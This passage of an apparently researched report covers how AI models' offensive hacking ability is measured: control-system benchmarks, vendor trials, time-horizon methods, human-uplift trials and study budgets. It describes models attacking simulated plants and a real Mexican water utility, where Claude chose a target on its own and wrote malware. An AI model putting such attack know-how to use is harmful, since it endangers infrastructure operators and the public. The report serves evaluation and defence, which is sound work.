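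The researchers tested five models three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 86.4%, ahead of Qwen3.5 (76.6%), GPT-5 mini (75.4%), MiniMax M2.5 (74.9%) and GPT-5 nano (43.3%).

These averages depend heavily on the scaffold. Keppler and colleagues wrote a set of tools for industrial protocols, which let a model read or change a value on a device with a single call. Without these tools, the model has to do the same thing from an ordinary command line. The difference was largest on the live tasks:

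| Model | Live tasks, command line only | Live tasks, with industrial tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

An evaluator who tested GPT-5.1 with only a command line might have concluded that it understood substations in theory but often failed in practice. With industrial tools, the same model completed almost every task. An attacker needs to write such tools only once, so the higher score better indicates what a well-prepared attacker could get from the model. Anyone who tests models on control systems should either supply industrial tools or state that the score is a minimum.

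CritBench is well suited to a small nonprofit. The code is public, and the median GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three cents. Germany's Helmholtz Association and KASTEL Security Research Labs paid for the research, so no security vendor had a stake in the result. But the simulation has no electricity, and its circuit breaker is only a value in a program. It also leaves out the manufacturers' own relay software, which may behave differently. GPT-5.1 scored 98.1% on the live tasks, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the stronger models released since.

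AISI's Cooling Tower is a range, so the agent has to complete a whole attack, in this case one with seven steps. The institute's other range, The Last Ones, has 32, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The institute ran seven models on the two ranges, the oldest from August 2024 and the newest from February 2026. Each doubling of the computing used per attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the institute saw no sign of this levelling off.

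Cooling Tower has fewer steps than The Last Ones but isn't easier. The first version of Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones but got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower. An evaluator could test skill with control systems separately by starting some runs past that part, next to the controllers.

### Real controllers

In PLCBench, the AI model starts with network access to the controllers. Zhou and colleagues, from two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol, used four commercial controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. They connected each to a computer that simulated a physical process. The simulation sent sensor readings to the controller, and the controller's commands changed the simulation. This setup, called hardware-in-the-loop, let them test real controllers without buying boilers or water tanks, or risking an explosion or flood.

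The test used four processes: a water tank, a heating system, a mixing and evaporation process, and a set of four connected tanks. The agent was told the controller's network address, how the process worked and which dangerous condition to cause, such as overheating. It wasn't told which protocol the controller used or which parts of its memory mattered. It had 100 actions and one hour to cause the condition and hold it for 30 seconds. Some processes had protection against this. The heating system, for example, forced cooling if the temperature rose too far, so an agent that only turned up the heat would fail.

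Before testing any models, the researchers left each setup running for an hour to check that the dangerous condition didn't arise by itself. They then ran a script that used inside knowledge to show that the goal was achievable. Other evaluators should copy both checks, because a faulty setup can otherwise be mistaken for a model's success or failure.

Zhou and colleagues tested five models three times on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs. The agents succeeded in 75 of them, or 31.3%, but the models differed so much that this average is of little use.

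| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | 95% interval | Setups beaten at least once, out of 16 | Setups beaten all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 (79.2%) | 66.7% to 91.7% | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31.3%) | 16.7% to 45.8% | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (18.8%) | 4.2% to 37.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (16.7%) | 4.2% to 31.3% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10.4%) | 0% to 22.9% | 3 | 0 |

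Three runs on the same setup tend to give similar results, and the intervals account for this. The researchers counted refusals as failures.

They also recorded how far each run got:

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service on the network | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 |
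| Pushed the process into a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full dangerous condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures happened at two points. In 98 runs the agent never read any data, and 96 of those were on two of the four controllers, the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi. The researchers had only one controller for each protocol, so they can't tell whether the protocol or something else about the device caused the difficulty. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that the process used but couldn't produce the full dangerous condition. The four tanks were especially hard because the agent had to overfill one while keeping the level in another within a narrow range.

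GPT-5.5's failures differed from those of the weaker models. Eight of its ten came before it had changed a relevant value, while it was still trying to communicate with the controller or find the right value to change. It succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed one. Kaspersky's account of human attackers, by contrast, suggests that communicating with a controller is easy and understanding the machinery is hard.

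The comparison is not entirely fair to the humans, because agents in PLCBench received a description of the process and could watch it respond to each change. In a separate comparison, giving agents more information about the process raised their success rate after a relevant change from 44.2% to 64.0%. The simulations were also much simpler than a real refrigeration plant. An intruder in a real plant might see much less of the process, and the operators might notice something wrong and intervene. Still, PLCBench is the best evidence here that a model can work out how to disturb a physical process by trial and error. The team plans to release a version that runs entirely in software, so evaluators without controllers could repeat part of the work.

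### Two vendors' trials

Booz Allen, a US government consultancy that also sells cybersecurity services, has a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitates a factory. It contains hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the models reached all eight objectives the company had set. The operators told them only which ranges of network addresses they could work in. In the last test, the models found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. In one run, a model got from the outer defences to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

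The models had to wait for human approval before taking any physical action. This sensible precaution wouldn't inflate the result as long as the person only said yes or no. A bigger problem is that Help Net Security doesn't name the models or say how many attempts they needed. The score of eight out of eight could mean that they met every objective on every attempt, or that they met each one only once after many failures.

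The models relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' normal protocols. They often found another way when a defence stopped them, but the defences had some effect. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting once prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The trial is good evidence that AI can attack a factory whose owner never changed the default passwords, but much weaker evidence about a factory with better security.

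Forescout, which sells software for monitoring the devices on company and industrial networks, tried a narrower and more difficult task. Its researchers already had a working attack on one controller from the German company WAGO and wanted to adapt it to a similar controller. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Opus 4.6. Claude had a physical controller to test on, but not the controller's source code or a debugger (a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs).

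Claude eventually produced a working attack, but only with a lot of help from a researcher, who steered it out of dead ends, corrected false leads and explained parts of the controller's software. The last stage alone took a session of eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in model access. Once the attack worked, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations of it in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack so that they could control the device remotely, and one attempt destroyed the controller.

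Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without breaking the controller. The trial covered only one attack on one device, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. It also tested a method that attackers often don't need. Forescout says that recent attackers of US water plants didn't need sophisticated methods, because the controllers were exposed to the internet. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted water utilities in 12 US states, changing passwords and temporarily stopping operators from monitoring their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service.

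Nobody at Forescout did the same job without Claude, so the trial doesn't show how much the AI helped, if at all. A human uplift study could show this. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up to pay for research, has given the company Nemesys Insights a grant for an "ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Nemesys does not appear to have published any results. They would be valuable because none of the six tests above measures uplift.

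### The attack on a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used AI to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack from more than 350 recovered items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program that the attacker used once inside the networks. OpenAI's models processed the data the attacker collected. An OpenAI spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material, and that the company had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

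The attacker had shown no earlier interest in control systems and no real knowledge of them. While surveying the utility's office network, Claude found a server that passed information between the office and the industrial equipment. It recognised the server's importance without being told and chose it as a target. It then tried many likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

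Dragos sells security for industrial systems, so it benefits when utilities worry about attacks. Its chief executive also refers to Dragos' non-public work with frontier AI labs, which might make the company reluctant to criticise them. Dragos' conclusions are fairly restrained. It says the models gave the attacker no new way to attack industrial equipment, but made the equipment easier to find and sped up the work.

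### Planning, access and physical effect

The Monterrey case makes the Frenos results more believable, because Claude found a promising target by itself in a real network, whereas Frenos told its models what the target was. It also makes them less worrying, because even a correct plan failed without the password. PLCBench runs begin with the controller already within reach, which is roughly the point where the Monterrey attack failed.

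Access seems to depend heavily on ordinary security. Models got through Booz Allen's factory largely with default passwords, and a login page without an easily guessed password stopped the attacker in Monterrey. It would be a mistake to rely on such defences for long, because GPT-4.1 was already an old model at the time of the Monterrey attack, and both Astra models have since beaten Zero Energy, a hardened office network. AISI hasn't put a control system behind that network, so these tests don't yet show whether the same models could get from a well-defended office to the machinery.

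There is some evidence that AI models can cause physical effects, but it is limited. GPT-5.5 could hold a simple simulated process in a dangerous condition, and Booz Allen's models could move a robotic arm. Neither test shows that a model can deliberately wreck a complicated plant. The only equipment that an AI is known to have destroyed in these tests is Forescout's controller, and that was an accident. A model that doesn't understand the machinery could still be dangerous, because it could cause the same kind of accident in a working plant.

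The most useful next test would cover the whole attack, from an office network to an industrial process like those in PLCBench, with results reported for every run. A small evaluator could build a first version entirely in software and borrow real controllers later to check the results.

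## Measuring models against human attackers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the UK institute's expert puzzles. That score is useful for comparing the model with others, but it's a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, because the test's designers could have raised the score by adding easier puzzles or lowered it by adding harder ones. A reader also needs to know who else could solve these puzzles and how long it would take them.

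AISI grades its tasks by the skill they require, from "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst who knows little about security) to "expert". These grades are easy to understand but coarse, since one expert task may take an hour and another a day. Time horizons and human uplift studies allow more precise comparisons.

### How the time-horizon method works

The mathematics comes from exam design. Item response theory gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty, and uses the gap between them to predict the chance of a correct answer. METR's researchers treated the AI model as the student, and used the time a skilled person needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus Research, borrowed the method for hacking. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, followed four steps:

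1. Record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert.
2. Run the model on every task and note which ones it solves.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The human times are the expensive part of the comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow person affects the result less. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since an expert who gives up after six hours isn't counted.

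The curve in step 3 is:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, *β*, controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so *p* depends on the number of doublings between *t* and *h*.

For example, a model might have a horizon of 192 minutes (3.2 hours) and attempt a task that takes an expert 48 minutes. The horizon is four times the length of the task, or two doublings, so their base-2 logarithms differ by 2. If we assume a slope of 0.6, the exponent is −1.2 and exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, so the chance of success is 1/1.30, or about 77%. The same model would succeed about 23% of the time on a task four times as long as its horizon (12.8 hours).

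Evaluators can also choose a stricter threshold than 50%. With the same assumed slope, this model's 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes. One study's 50% horizon isn't comparable with another's 80% horizon, because the same model can have a horizon of three hours in the first study and well under an hour in the second.

A horizon of 3.2 hours describes how long the work takes a human, and the model may finish in a few minutes. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the test. Human time predicts difficulty for a model only roughly. The AI Security Institute notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

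To measure progress, researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double on that curve. A doubling time of six months means horizons quadruple in a year.

### Six minutes, then three hours

Peters published his rough version in July 2025, as a hobby project he paid for himself. He used 552 tasks from five collections. The shortest, such as supplying one missing word in a command, took a person about a second. The longest was a competition puzzle that took the first successful team 25 hours. He needed the very short tasks because very old models such as GPT-2 fail at almost anything longer, and it's impossible to fit a useful curve to the results of a model that never succeeds.

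The best models he tested had a 50% horizon of six minutes, roughly a tenth of what METR had found for software engineering. Horizons had doubled about every five months.

The six-minute estimate is doubtful partly because Peters, a software engineer rather than a security specialist, estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model. Only the 40 Cybench puzzles had times from real competitions, and those were "first blood" times, the time the fastest team took. A reader pointed out that the fastest of many teams is much quicker than a typical expert, and Peters agreed that this could help explain the low horizons. Suppose a model solves half of a set of puzzles that each typically take a professional eight hours. If the fastest team took two hours on each, a researcher using first blood times would record a horizon of two hours instead of eight.

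First-blood times can also overstate how long a puzzle takes to solve, because teams sometimes work on several puzzles one after another and the recorded time may include hours spent on the others.

Peters also ran each model only once per task and limited it to 25 actions or fewer. The small o4-mini model scored slightly better than OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he thought was most likely due to chance.

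Lyptus Research published a much better version in April 2026. Peters and his colleague Jack Payne, who led the work, had planned to add flaws in real software, run each model three to five times per task, and pay professionals for time estimates. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), the study drew on seven collections of tasks (CyBashBench, NL2Bash, InterCode CTF, NYU CTF, Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym). Lyptus produced a dataset of 291 tasks, with records of how people completed them and time estimates that ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate.

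Lyptus tested 15 models, from GPT-2 to models from early 2026. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024, and the two newest leading models were above both trend lines. GLM-5, which anyone can download, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

Most of the increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours must come from better measurement. The best models in the two studies came out about eight months apart, so if the whole 32-fold increase were real progress, horizons would have doubled about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Professional estimates probably raised the human times, and the models could use more tokens, with a budget of two million per task according to The Decoder. Even that budget was too small, since a larger one more than tripled GPT-5.3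 Codex's horizon.

The doubling times differ too. The 2025 version's five months covers models since 2019, so it should be compared with 9.8 months, not 5.7. The oldest models probably explain the difference. If the horizon was six minutes in mid-2025 and had doubled every five months, GPT-2's horizon in 2019 would have been a few hundredths of a second, shorter than any task in the study. The Decoder reports that Lyptus later estimated GPT-2's horizon at about 30 seconds.

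I would put little weight on either of the long trends. Lyptus had only three models from before 2024, and testers can't easily add more because the companies have withdrawn many old models from public use, as Peters found. The trend since 2024 covers less time but rests on more models and on tasks closer to real attacks.

Ten professionals are also a small group to represent human skill across all of hacking. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, the advertisement for the study, offered them tasks matched to their skills. This is sensible, because a specialist in websites may be bad at breaking encryption. But it means that models are compared with a different specialist for each kind of task, and no single attacker would be that fast at all of them. Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a grant page, puts the payments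 to the experts at about $10,000. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would buy about 100 hours, enough for only a few attempts at tasks that take most of a day.

If the experts were all twice as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. If researchers overestimate the time needed for long tasks more than for short ones, models will appear to improve faster than they really do, because the newer models are the ones that can solve long tasks.

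Leaked solutions can also make horizon estimates too long. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of his 2025 tasks had been in the models' training data, and models also searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access. The 2026 study reused all five of his task collections.

### The UK institute's doubling times

The AI Security Institute applies the same method to its own short tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It prefers an 80% threshold and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

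In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, whether it used the 50% or the 80% threshold. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute says it can't yet tell whether these results are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

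| Estimate | Threshold | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | Since 2019 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Earlier models | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, April 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, April 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

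The estimate of yearly growth doubled between November and February, so it is risky to plan as if the doubling time were constant. But the more recent figures agree fairly well. Lyptus and the institute used different tasks, experts and thresholds and got doubling times of 5.7 and 4.7 months, respectively. The institute calculates from METR's data that horizons in software engineering have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. When it recalculated its own trend leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The fast pace is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one team's methods.

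The method is now close to the limit of what it can measure, because the best models fail too rarely. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, so calculating one requires tasks that the model often fails. The institute's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of these six every time with the token limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time, and success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

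The token limit therefore keeps the measure usable but makes the strongest models look weaker than they are. Longer tasks would be a better solution, but they are the hardest to time, and the institute already has only a few human completion times for its six longest. These estimates don't include GPT-6 Astra, which came out months later.

Horizons from short tasks also may not apply to whole networks. The institute estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated company network, takes an expert 14 to 20 hours. For a model with Opus 4.6's horizon, the formula and the assumed slope of 0.6 give a 17% to 22% chance of finishing it on each attempt. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, which at those odds would happen by bad luck about 9% to 16% of the time. But the model had a budget 50 times larger on the network than in the Lyptus study, so its chance should have been higher than the formula gives.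 A long attack across a network may be harder for a model than a single puzzle that takes a person the same time.

Human times can also help track how quickly hacking ability spreads. AISI found that on its short tasks, GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Lyptus had estimated that those two models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a professional about three hours. By the summer of 2026, then, anyone could probably download a model with roughly that ability.

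### RAND's randomised trial

A time horizon measures what a model can do alone. Governments also want to know whether a model can make unskilled people capable of carrying out attacks, and testing that requires human participants.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which volunteers get access to the model. If volunteers could choose, the more skilled or motivated ones might pick the model, and the researchers would mistake their skill for the model's help. With random assignment, if the two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is probably due to the model.

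Aguirre and colleagues ran such a trial for the UK institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with more technical experience, and half of them could use AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

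The challenges formed three attack chains, in which each stage led to the next. They covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

RAND found little clear benefit from AI. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The differences in chain completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed, so chance could explain them.

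The trial was too small to reliably detect even a fairly large effect, so these results don't show that AI was no help. If 30% of novices could finish the easiest chain without AI and 48% could with it, researchers would need about 114 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. RAND had 157 participants in total, at all skill levels.

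The harder chains had the opposite problem, because when nearly everyone fails, researchers can't distinguish a useless model from one that gets people halfway. RAND recommends that future studies concentrate on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little extra help could produce many more successful attacks. Researchers would also learn more from testing these tasks than from counting the people who finished the whole chain.

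Another weakness of the speed comparison is that it includes only people who finished. AI may have helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have failed, and their times would raise the AI group's average and hide part of the benefit.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. It helped them less with the later stages. If this is right, chatbots mainly increased the number of people who might try an attack, at least in 2025.

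Data from a hacking competition suggest the opposite pattern for skill. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. But the teams apparently decided for themselves whether to use AI, so those that used it may already have been the strongest of the elite teams and the weakest of the less skilled ones. RAND's trial is better evidence of AI's effect, though its results are less striking.

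The difference could also be real. An agent that runs commands by itself may be most useful to experts, because they notice when it goes wrong, but they learn little from a chatbot that explains the basics.

### The same challenges without the volunteers

RAND's results were out of date almost as soon as it published them. When Sperisen and colleagues tried Claude Code on the same challenges, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each one in under an hour. Nearly everyone in the trial had failed to solve the harder challenges, including people with some background in cybersecurity. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

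RAND's researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that neither novices nor fairly technical people could manage with a 2025 chatbot. I think this is probably right, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it, because the researchers typed the instructions themselves and knew what a stuck process looked like. A real beginner might not notice that a process was stuck, or might give up during installation. RAND acknowledges that installation could still deter some people, but expects it to become less of an obstacle quickly, partly because chatbots can help with it.

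The later study used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so RAND can't tell how much each change contributed. An evaluator could find out by running one of the 2025 models as an agent on the same challenges, or by giving novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

In the retest, one model found and used the progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money. RAND treats this as a warning that attackers could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. The leftover progress also made the target easier for the second model, so its time and cost on that target aren't a fair measure of its ability. Evaluators can prevent this by resetting every target between runs.

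Once an agent can do a task alone, a trial that compares people with and without AI becomes less informative, because almost everyone with the agent will succeed. It is more useful to compare the agent alone with the agent helped by a person.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) shows how to collect both kinds of result at once. Its researchers gave 41 people an AI assistant during a live university-level competition and recorded everything they asked it. They also ran several agents on the same challenges without human help. Because every participant had the assistant, the study can't measure uplift over people working alone, but adding a randomly chosen group without AI would make that possible.

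No such comparison exists for the models that beat Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardened network. According to Help Net Security, the institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but it noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results. An expert working with GPT-6 Astra may therefore be more dangerous than the model working alone.

### Attacking when somebody is watching

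These comparisons mostly use targets that no one is actively defending, which affects the human results as well as the models'. An expert who doesn't have to hide can scan a whole network at once and try hundreds of passwords, but on a real network would work slowly and check for signs of detection. Human times on undefended puzzles are therefore too short to represent real attacks. It isn't clear whether the performance of models or people would drop more if defenders were watching. A model can keep working for days, but it may set off alarms that an experienced intruder would avoid.

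Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out the benefit of AI to defenders. They want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond. The AI Security Institute also plans to add active defences to its ranges.

Human defenders would make the tests more realistic but the results harder to compare. RAND warns that the results would depend on the defenders' skill, and that such tests cost much more to build. A small evaluator could start with an automated defender like the one in some of AgentCyberRange's networks. It would be less resourceful than a person, but it would follow the same rules in every run, so the evaluator could time human experts and AI agents against the same defender.

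## Staff, computing and the cost of a study

Lyptus Research spent about $70,000 on its comparison of AI models with ten security professionals. Another team asked donors for up to $3.85 million. Most of the difference is because Lyptus took its tasks from public collections, while the other team planned to pay specialists to create new attack scenarios.

Running the models takes up a small share of both budgets. That share is likely to grow, because the strongest models can now work on a single attack for many hours, and a tester who stops them early to save money may badly underestimate their abilities.

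### The people a study needs

| Role | Work | How a small group can fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher | Chooses the question and the tests, writes up the results | Own staff |
| Research engineer | Connects the models to the tasks, runs them, reads the transcripts | Own staff |
| Task builders | Design puzzles or networks and check that they work | Contract, or public tasks |
| Human experts | Attempt tasks against the clock or estimate how long they take | Hourly contract |
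| Range operator | Hosts the simulated networks, resets them, repairs faults | Contract or hosted service |
| Statistician | Works out how many runs the study needs, checks the analysis | Short contract |

One person can do several of these jobs. Two of Lyptus's own people worked on the study. Jack Payne, the research engineer, led it, and Sean Peters supervised. They hired human experts by the hour, offering up to $100 an hour for a minimum of 6 to 12 hours, and 30 hours or more to people whose skills fitted the tasks especially well. Experts could also volunteer. Ten people working the minimum at the top rate would cost $6,000 to $12,000, which fits the $10,000 that Lyptus reports.

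People who can build realistic attacks are harder to find than people who can attempt them, and building them takes longer. The $3.85 million proposal relied on former US military cyberwarfare operators to design the scenarios and on New York University academics to suggest ideas and check the results.

Only tests on simulated networks need a range operator, and a company can do the job. SpecterOps, which helped build the UK AI Security Institute's ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios in its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. It also builds networks to order and hosts them, running several copies at once. Hack The Box launched a similar service for businesses and governments in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Even with a hosted range, the evaluator needs somebody who can tell a model's failure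 from a fault in the network.

Few small groups can afford a full-time statistician. In *Measuring attack selection as an emergent capability*, a funding request on Manifund, Peters wrote that he was still learning the advanced statistics he needed for a related project. He considered paying specialists to briefly review his methods for mistakes. Joel Becker of METR commented that METR deliberately keeps its statistics fairly simple, partly because simple methods are easier to explain and leave less room for error. A few hours of a statistician's time are most useful before the runs begin, because later analysis cannot make up for too few runs.

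### Two budgets

The larger proposal was Alex Leader's *Offensive Cyber Kill Chain Benchmark for LLM Evaluation*, a plan to build 25 to 40 scenarios and test eight to ten models on them. A kill chain is the series of stages in an attack, from first surveying the target to stealing its data. Some scenarios would involve attacking mobile phones or coordinating an attack across several machines. The team also planned to measure how well models avoided detection, which most existing tests do not measure.

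| Cost | Lyptus, spent | Kill-chain benchmark, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | About $50,000 | About 5%, or $140,000 to $190,000 |
| Outside specialists | About $10,000 | About 85%, or $2.4 million to $3.3 million |
| Model use | About $10,000 | Part of the line below |
| Infrastructure and other running costs | About $5,000 | About 10%, or $285,000 to $385,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $2.85 million to $3.85 million |

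Lyptus gives its total as about $70,000, but the items add up to $75,000. Rounding may explain the difference, since all the figures are approximate. In the kill-chain budget, the 5% for personnel includes some security consultants, and the 10% covers computing, legal and administrative costs.

Lyptus's salaries were low for the amount of work. Peters budgeted $8,000 a month for himself, then reduced this after donors approved the grant. At $8,000 a month, $50,000 pays for about six months of one person's time. An organisation that competes with technology companies for engineers would probably pay far more for the same study.

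The Lyptus study also took longer than planned, and a later grant covered the shortfall. When Peters requested his second grant, he allowed at most $4,000 for experts and $4,500 for running costs. The finished study cost about $10,000 for experts and $15,000 for models, infrastructure and other running costs. The comparison isn't exact, because his first grant may have covered some of these costs, but a group that copies the study should still base its budget on what the study actually cost.

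The kill-chain team would have spent more on a single scenario than Lyptus spent on its whole study. The specialists would have received about $97,000 per scenario if the minimum of $2.85 million paid for 25 scenarios, or $82,000 if the full amount paid for 40. Even these figures may have been too low. Leader was already running a $2.1 million project to test AI on cyber-defence, and at the turn of 2026 its website had three scenarios, with a fourth due that January. Reusing software from that project would have saved some work, but the new project would still have had to produce 25 scenarios for not much more money.

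Donors on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects, had pledged nothing to the kill-chain benchmark 36 days before the offer closed on 6 February 2026. Leader's team was also applying to another funder, so the benchmark may have gone ahead without money from Manifund.

Palisade Research, which keeps a permanent team, spent about $1.5 million in the 2024 tax year, according to *Palisade Research*, Impala's summary of the charity's finances. That would pay for 20 studies like the one by Lyptus, but it covered everything Palisade did that year, so it doesn't show the cost of a single test.

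### The price of an unpublished flaw

Some test materials are expensive even when staff pay is low. A customer asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, undisclosed flaws (zero-days). Chris Canal, the company's chief executive, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about these flaws on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

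At those prices, a benchmark with ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model on it. The flaws wouldn't stay useful for long, because once the software's developer publishes a fix for one, later models may be trained on descriptions of it.

There are cheaper ways to get the same kind of test. AgentCyberRange, by researchers at Fudan, included 18 unpublished flaws in its web applications, which would have cost $900,000 to $1.8 million at Canal's prices. Their market value was probably much lower, since buyers pay most for flaws in the phones and systems that their targets use. Another option is to let the model search real software and have experts confirm what it finds. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several new flaws, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. One AI company told Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new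 flaws. A small nonprofit that took this approach would avoid a large purchase but need many hours of expert checking, and the search may find nothing.

### How the token budget changes the result

A long attack uses many tokens because the model has no memory of earlier steps. At every step, the scaffold has to send it a record of the attack so far. If that record averages 50,000 tokens, an attack of 1,000 steps uses 50 million tokens, even if the model writes very little. Scaffolds can condense the older parts of the record so that the model can continue for longer without filling its context window.

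Testers used to lose little by setting low limits on tokens or turns (steps by the model), because models got stuck early and extra tokens only raised the bill. This changed with the models of late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment in which the institute raised its usual limit to 50 million tokens and Irregular raised its own to 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. They solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

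The effect on time horizons is larger. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens per task instead of two million. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours.

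A simple formula makes these results easier to compare. Suppose the horizon *h* grows as a power of the token budget *B*:

h₂/h₁ = (B₂/B₁)^k

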